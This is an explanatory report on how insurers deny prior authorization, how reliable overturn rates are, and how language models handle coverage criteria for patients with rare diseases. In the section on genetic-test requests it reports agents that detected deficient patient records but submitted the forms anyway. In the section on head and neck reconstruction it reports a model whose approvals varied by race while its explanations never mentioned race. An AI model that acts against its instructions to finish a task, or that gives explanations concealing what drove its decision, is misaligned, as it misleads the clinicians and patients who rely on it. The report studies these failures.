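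Even when the right policy exists, its criteria may require expert judgment. A 2024 draft of UnitedHealthcare's *Whole Exome and Whole Genome Sequencing (for Louisiana Only)* covers exome sequencing only if the patient's symptoms do not fit "a well-defined syndrome" that has its own gene test. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid unnecessary sequencing, but to apply it to the four-year-old, a reviewer has to know which syndromes cause seizures and delayed speech, and how closely the child's symptoms match each one. Two geneticists could disagree about whether the child meets the criterion.

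The last step is hardest when the evidence for a treatment is thin. Doctors often prescribe drugs for rare diseases off-label, meaning for a use that regulators have not approved. Suppose the only published evidence for such a drug is a report on nine patients, seven of whom improved. A policy that requires controlled trials would rule the drug out, even though a disease this rare may never have a controlled trial.

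Whether seven out of nine is persuasive depends on how often patients improve without treatment. If half of them do, at least seven out of nine would improve about 9 percent of the time even if the treatment did nothing. If only 1 in 20 does, the chance is less than one in a million. A specialist may know roughly what that rate is, but neither the policy nor the patient's file is likely to include it. A language model may have learned the rate in training, or it may give a wrong one that sounds just as plausible.

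### What happens when a fact is missing

The most direct test of models on coverage criteria comes from South Korea. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, gave six models the national insurer's rules for drugs against cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. For each of 74 treatments, they wrote one case that met the rules, one that failed them and one that left out a fact needed to decide. The models had to classify each case as "eligible," "ineligible" or "undeterminable."

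| Correct answer | Share of cases each model got right |
|---|---|
| Eligible | 93–99% |
| Ineligible | 86–97% |
| Undeterminable | 45–70% |

When a missing fact made eligibility impossible to determine, the models often answered "eligible" anyway. GPT-5.4 did so in half of these cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model overall, in 28 percent. The models answered "ineligible" in only 0 to 5 percent of these cases. Telling them to check the criteria one by one made no significant difference.

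The models did worst on uterine cancer, where they recognized only 17 percent of the undeterminable cases. Seo and colleagues link this to the complexity of the rules, since one uterine cancer treatment has 11 coverage conditions. But the rules for ovarian cancer have just as many conditions on average, and the models recognized 64 percent of the undeterminable ovarian cases. Where the insurer put a condition also mattered. The models often ignored subheadings that limited a drug to one purpose, and most missed a footnote that limited certain drugs to designated hospitals. Exceptions for unusual patients may well appear in footnotes too.

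In prior authorization, an error like this would usually help the patient, because the insurer would approve a drug without full proof of eligibility. In South Korea, the insurer reviews claims after treatment, so a hospital that trusted the model could have to cover the cost of the drug itself. To reduce mistaken approvals, an insurer could set its system to refer or reject incomplete requests. Patients with rare conditions might then wait longer or be denied coverage more often, because their files are more likely to lack something the criteria require.

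The test described invented patients in tidy lists of facts, and real records would probably be harder to judge. Seo and colleagues did not ask human reviewers to answer the same cases under the same conditions, so we don't know whether people would have done better. Developers have since released newer models.

### Requests for genetic tests

*Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for exome and genome sequencing, which doctors use to diagnose rare diseases. The models worked for the clinic rather than the insurer. They had to read an invented patient's record and fill in a form on a simulated insurer's website, but withhold the request if the record was deficient. The test included 836 records.

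Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95 percent of the tasks but almost never held back a deficient request. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash held back 17 percent of the deficient requests. When Nie and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to find problems in the deficient records without using the website, it found 91 percent of them. It could therefore detect most of the problems, but it didn't act on them when it had a form to complete.

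An insurer's system could have a similar weakness. A model may correctly list the gaps in a request when someone asks about them, but still issue a decision when its task is to clear a queue of requests. Testing the model on questions alone would not reveal this.

### Completing a whole review

*CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on complete reviews in a simulated insurer's office. The models had to take in the request, check the policy, record the nurse's and physician's reviews, issue a decision and write the letter. Each model attempted each of the 25 tasks three times.

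Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 41 percent of its attempts correctly. An attempt failed if any required step or document was wrong, even if the coverage decision was right, so the other 59 percent may include correct decisions. Some models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts, but it got only 12 percent of the tasks right all three times.

Chen and colleagues analyzed the failed attempts from all parts of their study, which also covered work by clinics and care managers. About 35 percent of the failures were due to poor clinical or procedural judgment, such as understanding a rule correctly but applying it wrongly to the patient. In another 13 percent, the model misread the criteria.

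In a further experiment, one copy of GPT-5.5 acted for the clinic and another for the insurer. They completed none of the 23 requests correctly. In five, the clinic's doctor was supposed to discuss the case with the insurer's doctor, but the models never arranged the conversation. This failure is serious for patients with rare conditions because the conversation may be a specialist's best chance to explain why the usual criteria don't fit.

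These results are from spring 2026, and newer models may do considerably better. But Chen and colleagues chose widely recognized procedures so that the right policy would be unambiguous, which made the tasks easier in that respect than many rare cases.

### When a model has too little to go on

A model may rely on details that shouldn't matter if a file lacks the facts needed to decide the case. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o act as an insurer's reviewer for patients with tongue cancer. It had to approve either a simple skin graft or a more complex operation that moves tissue and blood vessels from the forearm. The patients had the same cancer and general health but differed in traits such as age, sex and race.

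GPT-4o approved the complex operation for 73 percent of 30-year-old Asian men, 60 percent of white men and 30 percent of Black men of the same age. Its explanations did not mention race. Wu and colleagues had deliberately left out the details that surgeons use to choose between the operations. When they added details of the tumor and a statement that the complex operation would give better results, GPT-4o approved it for 99 to 100 percent of patients, whatever their age, sex or race. But it still approved the operation for 60 percent of people who used illicit drugs, compared with 100 percent of those with no history of substance use.

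GPT-4o is an old model, and the added statement made the answer nearly obvious. The paper's text also contradicts its table on the effect of socioeconomic status. The race results still suggest a risk for patients with rare diseases, because irrelevant details may influence the decision more if neither the policy nor the patient's file makes clear what the patient needs.

### Predicting whether an appeal will succeed

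A model could also help patients decide whether to challenge a denial. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) presents a collection of 8,311 documents (419 million words) for building and testing such tools. The documents include laws, regulators' guidance, coverage rules, clinical guidelines and descriptions of past appeals. The collection lacks commercial insurance contracts and many of insurers' medical policies, so a model often could not look up the rule behind a particular denial.

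Gartner used part of the collection to create a prediction task. A model is given a short description of a denial and must predict whether an external reviewer will uphold it or overturn it at least in part. The model can also answer that the description is insufficient. The cases come from three public databases of external reviews, one in New York and two in California.

Many of the descriptions reveal the outcome, so a model could score well by reading the outcome in the text. To prevent this, Gartner marked the background facts in 1,000 descriptions by hand and trained a small language model to pick out similar passages in the rest, leaving what a patient could have known before appealing. A second model labeled descriptions as sufficient or insufficient. Gartner processed 73,987 descriptions this way and set aside 9,745 cases for testing.

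| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting "upheld" | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown two examples | 53.2% |
| LegalBERT, trained on the task | 70.7% |
| DistilBERT, trained on the task | 73.3% |
| ClinicalBERT, trained on the task | 74.0% |

The first row is a simple calculation from the mix of outcomes. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, barely beat it. The trained models are tiny by current standards but did much better. Their scores suggest that a short description often contains clues about the outcome. For example, Gartner notes that reviewers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials of the hepatitis C drug Harvoni in California's state-regulated commercial plans.

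An accuracy of 74 percent is still too low for a patient to rely on. Accuracy may be lower for rare conditions, but Gartner does not report results by disease. A model can learn the pattern for Harvoni from many similar appeals, but a very rare disease may have no similar appeals to learn from. The safest answer would then often be "insufficient." Only 175 of the test cases have that label, so a model that never gave this answer would lose less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

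Gartner warns that a model could wrongly convince patients that they can't win an appeal, and that some might then go without care they need. He suggests that apps tell people who badly need coverage to ignore the prediction and get help from an expert. Even when the prediction is correct, a patient who reads only "likely to lose" may give up on an appeal worth making. For example, a 15 percent chance of winning coverage for a $60,000 drug is worth $9,000 on average, which is probably well worth the effort of appealing. If enough patients with the same disease give up, there will be no new appeals to show whether the prediction was wrong.

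Gartner also says that the models predict what reviewers will do, not what they should do. He advises against using them to automate the review of denials.

### How well do models diagnose rare diseases?

Researchers have tested models on diagnosing rare diseases far more than on judging coverage for them. The results depend heavily on how complete and orderly the information is.

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the real hospital notes of 1,000 patients for mentions of rare diseases, and medical students confirmed them in 145. Software then listed each patient's symptoms and other findings, about 128 on average, leaving out the rare disease itself. Five models had to name the ten rare diseases that best explained each list.

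The best model, Llama 3.3, ranked the correct disease first in 20 percent of cases and in its top ten in 40 percent. Most of the lists of findings contained at least one that was typical of the disease, but the models struggled to pick it out. Doctors did not attempt the same task. It may have been harder than a normal diagnosis, because many of the findings probably had nothing to do with the rare disease. All five models were openly available, and none is among today's strongest.

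Stronger models have done very well on other diagnostic tests. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed experienced physicians on real emergency cases, though it worked from information that clinicians had already written up. In another study they cite, three older models identified the right condition in 95 percent of scenarios when they received the full description, but in less than 35 percent when members of the public described the same scenarios in their own words. Neither study was specifically about rare diseases.

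High scores on rare diseases can also be misleading. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn that models may have seen published case reports during training, so a model could recognize a report instead of working out the diagnosis. *RareLens* (2026) notes that most existing tests of rare-disease diagnosis provide complete patient information and do not cover treatment. Its own collection of 42,836 rare-disease cases includes information on treatment and prognosis, so researchers could use it to build more realistic tests.

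### Does skill in diagnosis carry over to coverage?

A language model that fills gaps in a patient's record with likely facts may be good at diagnosis but bad at checking coverage criteria. If the record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably assume there was none. Seo and colleagues point out that an insurer's reviewer can't assume this, because the rules require evidence about earlier treatment.

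Coverage also depends on things that have little to do with the disease, such as the wording of the plan and which drugs the patient has already tried. In many coverage requests for rare conditions, the diagnosis is already certain, and the dispute is about whether a treatment is likely to work and whether a cheaper one would do. Tests of a model's diagnoses don't measure how well it judges either question.

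A model with broad medical training may draw on more information about a rare disease than the person who would otherwise review the request. A general reviewer might see a particular condition once in a career, whereas a model may have been trained on most of what doctors have published about it. It could recognize that two names refer to the same disease, or that the drug a policy requires patients to try first is dangerous for people with that disease. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, large models were far better than small ones at diagnosing the rarest diseases, so this advantage may grow as models improve.

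Whether patients benefit depends on what the insurer lets the model do. If the insurer tells it to mark each criterion as met or not met, the model may have no way to report that the criteria don't fit the patient. The insurer could instead ask it to flag such cases and explain the problem to a human reviewer.

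## What do overturned appeals say about how often denials are wrong?

No one knows which of the millions of denials that insurers issue each year are wrong, so critics often cite appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal, but patients appeal too few for those reversals to show how often denials are wrong overall. A federal audit of randomly chosen denials gives a better estimate, about 13 percent, though it used 2019 cases and was too small to show the rate for rare conditions.

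### How often insurers reverse their denials

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7 percent) of 52.8 million prior authorization requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed denials, and this overturn rate has been above 80 percent every year since 2019.

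Federal rules now also require insurers in Medicaid and the federally run Marketplace to post their denial and overturn rates online. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the largest insurers' first figures, which cover 2025.

| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Overturn rate | Lowest and highest overturn rates |
|---|---|---|---|
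| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 40% (Kaiser Permanente), over 90% (Centene) |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 22% (CVS), 81% (UnitedHealth) |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% | 16% (Health Care Service Corporation), 54% (Centene) |

KFF calculated its 2024 and 2025 figures for Medicare Advantage differently, so the change between them may not mean that insurers became much stricter. In these figures, the share of requests denied rose from 7.7 to 12 percent, and the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed fell from 80.7 to 67 percent. For 2024, KFF had the number of requests and appeals at each insurer and could add them up. For 2025, insurers had to publish only percentages, so KFF averaged these, weighted by each insurer's membership.

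The method can make a big difference. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One reverses 90 percent of 900 appealed denials, and the other reverses 40 percent of 100. Together they reverse 850 of 1,000, or 85 percent, but the average of their two rates is 65 percent. Something similar probably happened here. In 2024, Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials, compared with 19.9 percent at CVS, so Kaiser's low overturn rate hardly affected the total. In the 2025 average, Kaiser's rate counts in proportion to its membership.

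Denial rates are also hard to compare between insurers, because some receive more requests per member than others. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance denied 4.2 percent. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so each company issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

The figures for the two years also cover different cases. The 2025 overturn rates leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. They are supposed to include external reviews as well as insurers' own reconsiderations, but CMS seems to have clarified this only in early 2026, so some insurers may have counted differently.

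### How many denials could be wrong?

At the 2024 rates, 1,000 denials would turn out like this:

| What happened | Denials |
|---|---|
| Patient appealed, insurer reversed the denial | 93 |
| Patient appealed, insurer upheld the denial | 22 |
| Nobody appealed | 885 |

If insurers decide every appeal correctly, 93 of the denials were wrong and 22 were right. The other 885 could be either, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if all of them were right, to about 98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

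The general formula is:

error rate = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials that patients appeal, o is the overturn rate, and u is the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. Only u is unknown, and the overall error rate depends mostly on it. If 5 percent of unappealed denials are wrong, the overall error rate is about 14 percent. If half are wrong, it is about 54 percent. The overall error rate equals the overturn rate of 80.7 percent only if unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones.

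The same calculation can be done for particular kinds of care. In June 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who audits Medicare, published two reports on post-acute care in Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes their appeal figures, which cover requests made in June 2024. The table adds the lowest and highest error rates consistent with those figures, and the numbers alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

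| Denials | Appealed | Overturn rate | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | Nearly 100% |

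The overturn rate for nursing facility denials is more than twice the rate for long-term care hospital denials, but the lowest possible error rates differ by only four percentage points. Patients appealed twice as large a share of the hospital denials, which offsets most of the difference in overturn rates.

The figures for nH Predict are the least informative. The plaintiffs allege a 90 percent error rate because insurers or judges reversed more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal about 20 and win about 18, leaving about 9,980 unchallenged.

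The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that in June 2024, naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. But UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization by then, in which case the tool cannot explain UnitedHealth's reversals.

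### Why appealed denials differ from the rest

Patients and doctors presumably appeal when they think they can win. Suppose 200 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and patients appeal 93 of the wrong ones and 22 of the 800 correct ones. If insurers reversed just those 93 wrong ones, they would reverse 81 percent of the appealed denials, as they did in 2024, although only 20 percent of all denials were wrong.

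Overturn rates can also understate how often denials are wrong if people with good cases don't appeal. In a Commonwealth Fund survey of privately insured adults, reported in Medical Economics' *Doctor's orders aren't enough* (2026), only about half of those who had been denied coverage challenged the decision. Many of the others were unsure they had the right to, or doubted it would help. Half is still far more than the 11.5 percent in Medicare Advantage, perhaps because people remember serious denials better and some count a phone call to the insurer as a challenge.

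It is hard to guess which effect is stronger for patients with rare conditions. Someone who depends on a single drug has a strong reason to appeal, but the doctor may have to spend hours gathering evidence of a kind the insurer's criteria don't address.

Missing paperwork makes it harder to say whether a denial was wrong. If a clinic forgets to send a test result, the insurer may be right to deny the request on the file it has, and also right to approve it when the result arrives. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, AHIP made this point about the 2026 reports, saying that the inspector general had ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials. The patient has to wait whether or not the denial was justified. For post-acute care, an initial denial delayed the start of care by five to six days on average.

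Partial reversals also inflate the overturn rate. Suppose a doctor asks for 14 therapy sessions and the insurer refuses them all, then approves 10 on appeal. In KFF's 2024 figures, this counts the same as approving all 14, even though a patient who recovers slowly may need the last four sessions most. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 30 percent of people who appealed a prior authorization denial got the care their doctor had recommended and 25 percent got an alternative, so the success rate was either 30 or 55 percent, depending on whether alternatives are counted.

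Medicare Advantage insurers also have a particular incentive to reverse their own denials. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and a decision against the insurer hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. KFF points out that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse its decision. Some reversals may therefore be made to avoid that review, not because the denial was wrong. Medicaid managed care and Marketplace plans have no automatic review, which may help explain their lower overturn rates.

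This can't fully explain the 95 percent rate for nursing facilities, because the same rule applies to rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, where insurers reverse far fewer denials. Cost could be another reason. Original Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $43,000 for one in a long-term care hospital, so an insurer has more to gain from defending a hospital denial. Or the nursing facility denials may be wrong more often.

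In Original Medicare, overturn rates vary widely by type of care. In 2022, it reversed 28.7 percent of appealed prior authorization denials overall, but 63.9 percent of those for medical equipment and 22.2 percent of those for certain hospital outpatient services. An insurer's overturn rate could therefore change because patients request different types of care, even if its reviewers' accuracy stays the same.

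### What an audit of random denials found

Avoiding these problems requires examining denials whether or not patients appealed them. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After the auditors removed a few ineligible cases, 247 denials remained.

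Coding experts checked each denial against the coverage rules the insurer had cited. If the case depended on medical necessity, a doctor with a suitable specialty read the patient's records. If that doctor thought the care was necessary or wanted a second opinion, three doctors discussed the case. The audit counted such a denial as wrong only if all three agreed that the patient needed the care and a coding expert confirmed that the request met Medicare's rules.

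By this standard, 13.3 percent of the denials were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 percent. If the same share applied to the 4.1 million denials in 2024, about 545,000 would have been wrong.

Insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed. But most people didn't appeal, and insurers corrected only about one in five of all the wrongful denials within three months.

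The 13.3 percent estimate could be too low. If the first doctor thought the care was unnecessary, the auditors usually accepted the denial without asking anyone else. The reviewers also had only the records that insurers supplied, so a patient who qualified for care but whose clinic had sent poor notes would count as correctly denied. The estimate could also be too high, because CMS guidance at the time did not make clear when insurers could add their own criteria, and CMS might have considered some of those denials acceptable.

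The audit also gives reason to doubt that insurers decide appeals correctly. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6 percent of all denials. Yet in the audit, only 2.8 percent of denials were both wrong and soon reversed. So perhaps half of the reversals went to patients whose original files did not meet Medicare's rules. These patients may have sent better documents, or the insurer may have chosen not to contest the appeal. The comparison is rough, because the true figure behind the 2.8 percent could be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.7 percent. But if many reversals did not correct errors, even the 9 percent minimum for 2024 is too high.

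### How the wrongful denials happened

Many of the wrongful denials came from criteria that insurers had added to Medicare's own. One insurer refused to pay for a walker, estimated to cost $112, for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome, in which muscles weaken again decades after polio. The patient had received a cane within the past five years, and the insurer's criteria treated canes and walkers as similar devices and allowed only one every five years. The doctors on the panel concluded from the patient's history, therapy notes and risk of falling that a cane was no longer enough.

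A five-year limit doesn't work for someone who is getting weaker, though it may be reasonable for someone whose condition is stable. Medicare's rule for walkers had no such limit. Federal rules for coverage from 2024 onward state more clearly that Medicare Advantage criteria can't be stricter than original Medicare's, so this type of error may have become less common since the audit.

In other cases, insurers asked for documents they didn't need. One denied Botox injections for a bladder condition, saying it had no information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the clinic had sent those records with the request.

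The auditors also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and found that 18.1 percent of these were wrong. Most of the errors in the sample came from staff who overlooked something or from badly programmed software. At one insurer, the software used the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be out of network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. A programming error usually affects more claims than a misread file because it repeats until someone notices it.

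The audit doesn't show how often insurers wrongly deny patients with rare conditions. If 1 percent of the sampled denials concerned such patients, that would be only two or three denials. The audit also covers a single week in 2019, before insurers began using today's language models. The inspector general's 2026 reports use more recent data, but they are based on counts of denials and appeals rather than on doctors' reviews of a random sample of files.

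### How often external reviewers side with patients

External reviewers have no stake in defending the insurer's decision, so their rulings may be a better guide to how often denials are wrong. The best-known figure comes from the California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report*, which says that about 73 percent of people who asked for an independent medical review received the care they wanted. The department closed 5,204 of these reviews that year.

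Other figures are lower. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a *Health Affairs* study of 51,236 reviews in California, New York, Washington and Oregon from 2019 to 2023, in which reviewers overturned 46 percent of the denials. WHYY's *Pennsylvania program helps overturn 50% of health insurance denials in first year* reports a similar rate in Pennsylvania. California's 73 percent may be higher partly because it includes everyone who received the care, which could include people whose insurer approved it before a reviewer ruled.

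In New York, the share of denials that reviewers overturned rose from 38 percent in 2019 to almost 53 percent in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. The increase could mean that insurers are making more mistakes, that patients are bringing stronger cases, or that reviewers have become more generous.

By contrast, reviewers in California's system for injured workers overturned only 10.2 percent of treatment denials in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). That system received 201,037 applications, nearly 40 times the number of health insurance reviews closed in 2024. Workers may be appealing weaker cases, or the treatment guidelines may give reviewers less room to disagree, so the difference in rates doesn't show that health insurers are seven times as likely to be wrong.

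Very few denials reach an external reviewer. In New York, reviewers closed 51,394 cases in about six and a half years, or roughly 7,900 a year. The campaign group People's Action (2025) puts the number of denied claims in the state at more than 59 million a year, or about one review for every 7,500 denials. Many of those denials are clerical or fall outside the review system, but the reviewed cases are still a tiny and unusual sample. In most of them, the patient had already lost at least one appeal to the insurer.

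### Do the results differ by diagnosis?

The overturn rate varies widely by type of care. In New York, it ranged from 30 to 78 percent, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts*. In the four states with public data, reviewers overturned nearly a third of denials of genetic tests for cancer, according to UCSF's *Insurance Appeals*, far below the rate Gartner noted for the hepatitis C drug Harvoni.

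Studying rare diseases would be harder but should be possible. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend* offers every decision since 2001 for download, and the department publishes a summary of each case, so researchers could search for particular diseases. New York State's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 4910* lists treatment for a rare disease among the grounds for an external appeal, so the state could presumably report how often those appeals succeed.

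Small numbers would still make estimates imprecise. If reviewers overturned five of the ten denials on file for a disease, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. Researchers could group rare diseases, but that might combine patients whose tests insurers often wrongly refuse with others whose treatments have little evidence behind them. External review data alone would also not show how many patients with these diseases were denied coverage and never appealed.

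### What insurers don't have to publish

The 2025 figures combine all medical services into a few percentages for each insurer. They don't show what kind of care the insurer refused or which diagnoses the patients had, so nobody can use them to compare rare conditions with common ones.

They also leave out prescription drugs. This is a serious gap for people with rare diseases, whose most expensive and most disputed treatment is often a drug. An insurer could refuse every request for a particular rare-disease drug without changing its published denial rate.

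Employers' self-funded plans, which cover most workers with job-based insurance, publish no prior authorization data. Insurers that do publish their rates don't have to report how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0 percent of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

An overall denial rate can hide large differences between groups of patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers denied 12 percent of all requests for skilled nursing care, but 40 percent of requests for nursing home residents and 11 percent for everyone else. This difference gives regulators something specific to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since some residents may not have needed more than their usual care.

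Some of the missing data may become available. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish counts as well as percentages and report on drugs separately, but KFF notes that it would not require a breakdown by type of service. CMS is also testing more detailed reporting by Medicare Advantage plans, including by type of service, and expects to make it mandatory in 2027, but that data won't be available for several years. A bill in Congress would require these plans to report how many decisions they made using AI or other technology, which they don't have to disclose now.

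The inspector general has asked CMS to go further and regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that reviewed it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the idea, and HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* lists the recommendation as still open. None of these plans, as described, would add the patient's diagnosis. Insurers already have a diagnosis code for nearly every request, so they could report results for rare conditions as a group, although patients whose disease has no code of its own would be hard to count.

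## Are patients with rare diseases denied more often, and is software the cause?

Insurers don't publish denial rates by diagnosis, so nobody knows whether they refuse patients with rare diseases more often than other patients. They refuse many genetic tests, which are often the only way to diagnose a rare disease, but they put fewer restrictions on drugs for rare diseases than on other expensive drugs. Refusals often result from insurers' written coverage criteria, and researchers have yet to measure how much software adds to the number of refusals.

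### How often insurers refuse genetic tests

*Outcomes of prior authorization requests for genetic testing* (2021) covers 4,535 requests that geneticists at two Texas children's hospitals made in 2017 and 2018. About 80 percent had a favorable outcome, with a higher rate for public insurers (85.5 percent) than for private ones (70.3 percent). Of the tests that insurers approved and patients completed, 19 percent led to a diagnosis.

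An unfavorable rate of 20 percent is a little above the averages of 12 to 18 percent that KFF found for all medical services in 2025. It is still within the 2 to 25 percent range for individual insurers reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). The comparison is loose because the Texas requests are much older and come from only two hospitals.

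Zion, Berrios and Cohen (2023), in *Insurance denials and diagnostic rates in a pediatric genomic research cohort*, studied 801 children in a research program, 147 of whom (18 percent) had an insurance denial on record. Research testing then gave 16 of the 147 a diagnosis, and doctors immediately changed the care of eight of them. The denials for the other 131 weren't necessarily right, because a doctor can't know in advance which tests will find something. The program left out children whom an earlier test had already diagnosed, so the 18 percent may be too high for children in general.

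In both studies, private insurers refused more tests than public ones. *Study highlights barriers to genetic testing for Black children* (Schneider, 2025) describes a study of children with neurological conditions in St. Louis that found the reverse. The results may conflict because Medicaid rules differ between states. In the St. Louis study, 27 percent of Black patients and 15 percent of white patients went without the test for reasons other than denial.

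Adults may have more trouble. UCLA Health's *Patients face insurance hurdles for genetic testing, UCLA study says* describes 297 people, mostly adults, who never had the exome sequencing they were referred for. Nearly 43 percent of those whose doctors had recommended testing ran into insurance problems. The study included only people who had gone without the test, and some had been unable to find out whether their plan would pay, so this figure is not a denial rate. Brent Fogel, the neurologist who led the work, estimates that insurers deny testing to about half of his patients and that a quarter of appeals succeed.

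Laboratories' payment records look even worse. Insurers pay about 32 percent of claims for outpatient genome sequencing at GeneDx, a large laboratory, and a similar share for exome sequencing, according to its *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Yet about 98 percent of people with commercial insurance have a plan that covers exome sequencing in at least some circumstances. GeneDx billed 67 percent of its genome tests to insurers with a policy of covering them. Even if those insurers made all the payments, they paid for less than half of the tests billed to them.

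Insurers may leave a claim unpaid for nonmedical reasons. GeneDx deliberately accepted orders that insurers did not yet cover, and it told investors that it could fix most denials, partly through better paperwork. The company has an interest in reassuring investors, but if it is right, many of the patients whose claims were denied did qualify for the test.

Denial rates also miss the tests that doctors never request. In a survey described in *Barriers to Genetic Testing in Vascular Malformations*, 17 of 53 respondents ordered a single-gene test first because they worried that insurance would not cover a broader one.

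### What patient surveys can show

The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD, 2020) compared two surveys of people with rare diseases. In 1988 it interviewed 801 people by telephone, chosen at random from those who had contacted it for information. In 2019, 1,108 volunteers answered questions online. People who have fought with an insurer are probably more likely to contact an advocacy group or fill in its survey, so neither sample can give a reliable denial rate. NORD also did not survey patients with common diseases for comparison.

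The PAN Foundation's *More than half of patients report health insurance denied coverage* has a similar problem. The foundation, a charity that helps people pay for medicines, polled people with chronic diseases as well as rare ones. Its headline figure also counts patients rather than requests. If an insurer denies 12 percent of requests, a patient who has to make six requests has about a 54 percent chance (1 − 0.88⁶) of at least one denial, even if the insurer treats every request alike.

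### Drugs approved for rare diseases

Drugs for rare diseases are called orphan drugs. Researchers at Tufts Medical Center keep a database of the coverage policies that large private insurers post online, and compare each policy with the drug's label, which lists the uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved.

*Variation in US Private Health Plans' Coverage of Orphan Drugs* (Chambers et al., 2019) used the database to examine 5,000 coverage decisions for specialty drugs, which are mostly expensive and complex. Drug companies paid for the study.

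| | Orphan drugs | Other specialty drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Covered as the label describes | 70% | 53% |
| Covered with extra restrictions | 29% | 41% |
| Not covered | 1% | 6% |

Part of the gap probably exists because rare diseases have few treatments. Insurers usually restrict other specialty drugs by requiring patients to try a different drug first, which they can't do if no other drug exists. Insurers also varied widely around the average, restricting between 11 and 65 percent of orphan drugs.

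These figures describe policies, not patients. A policy that matches the label can still require prior authorization, and a reviewer can still misapply it.

The restrictions can be severe for particular diseases. *Patients' access to rare neuromuscular disease therapies varies across US private insurers* (Margaretos, Bawa and colleagues, 2022) examined 65 coverage policies for four drugs. Sixty added conditions that were not on the drug's label, and the other five did not cover the drug at all. The drug maker Genentech helped produce the study, and four costly drugs for muscle and nerve diseases are not typical of orphan drugs.

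One of the four is eteplirsen, which treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Six insurers covered it only for patients who could walk a minimum distance in six minutes. Three required 180 or 200 meters and the other three required 300, so a boy who could walk 250 meters would have met the requirement at only three of the six.

Another is edaravone, for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Thirteen of 16 insurers covered it only for people who had been ill for two years or less. ALS patients live an average of two to five years after diagnosis, so this rule can exclude people whose disease progresses slowly or whose doctors take a long time to recognize it.

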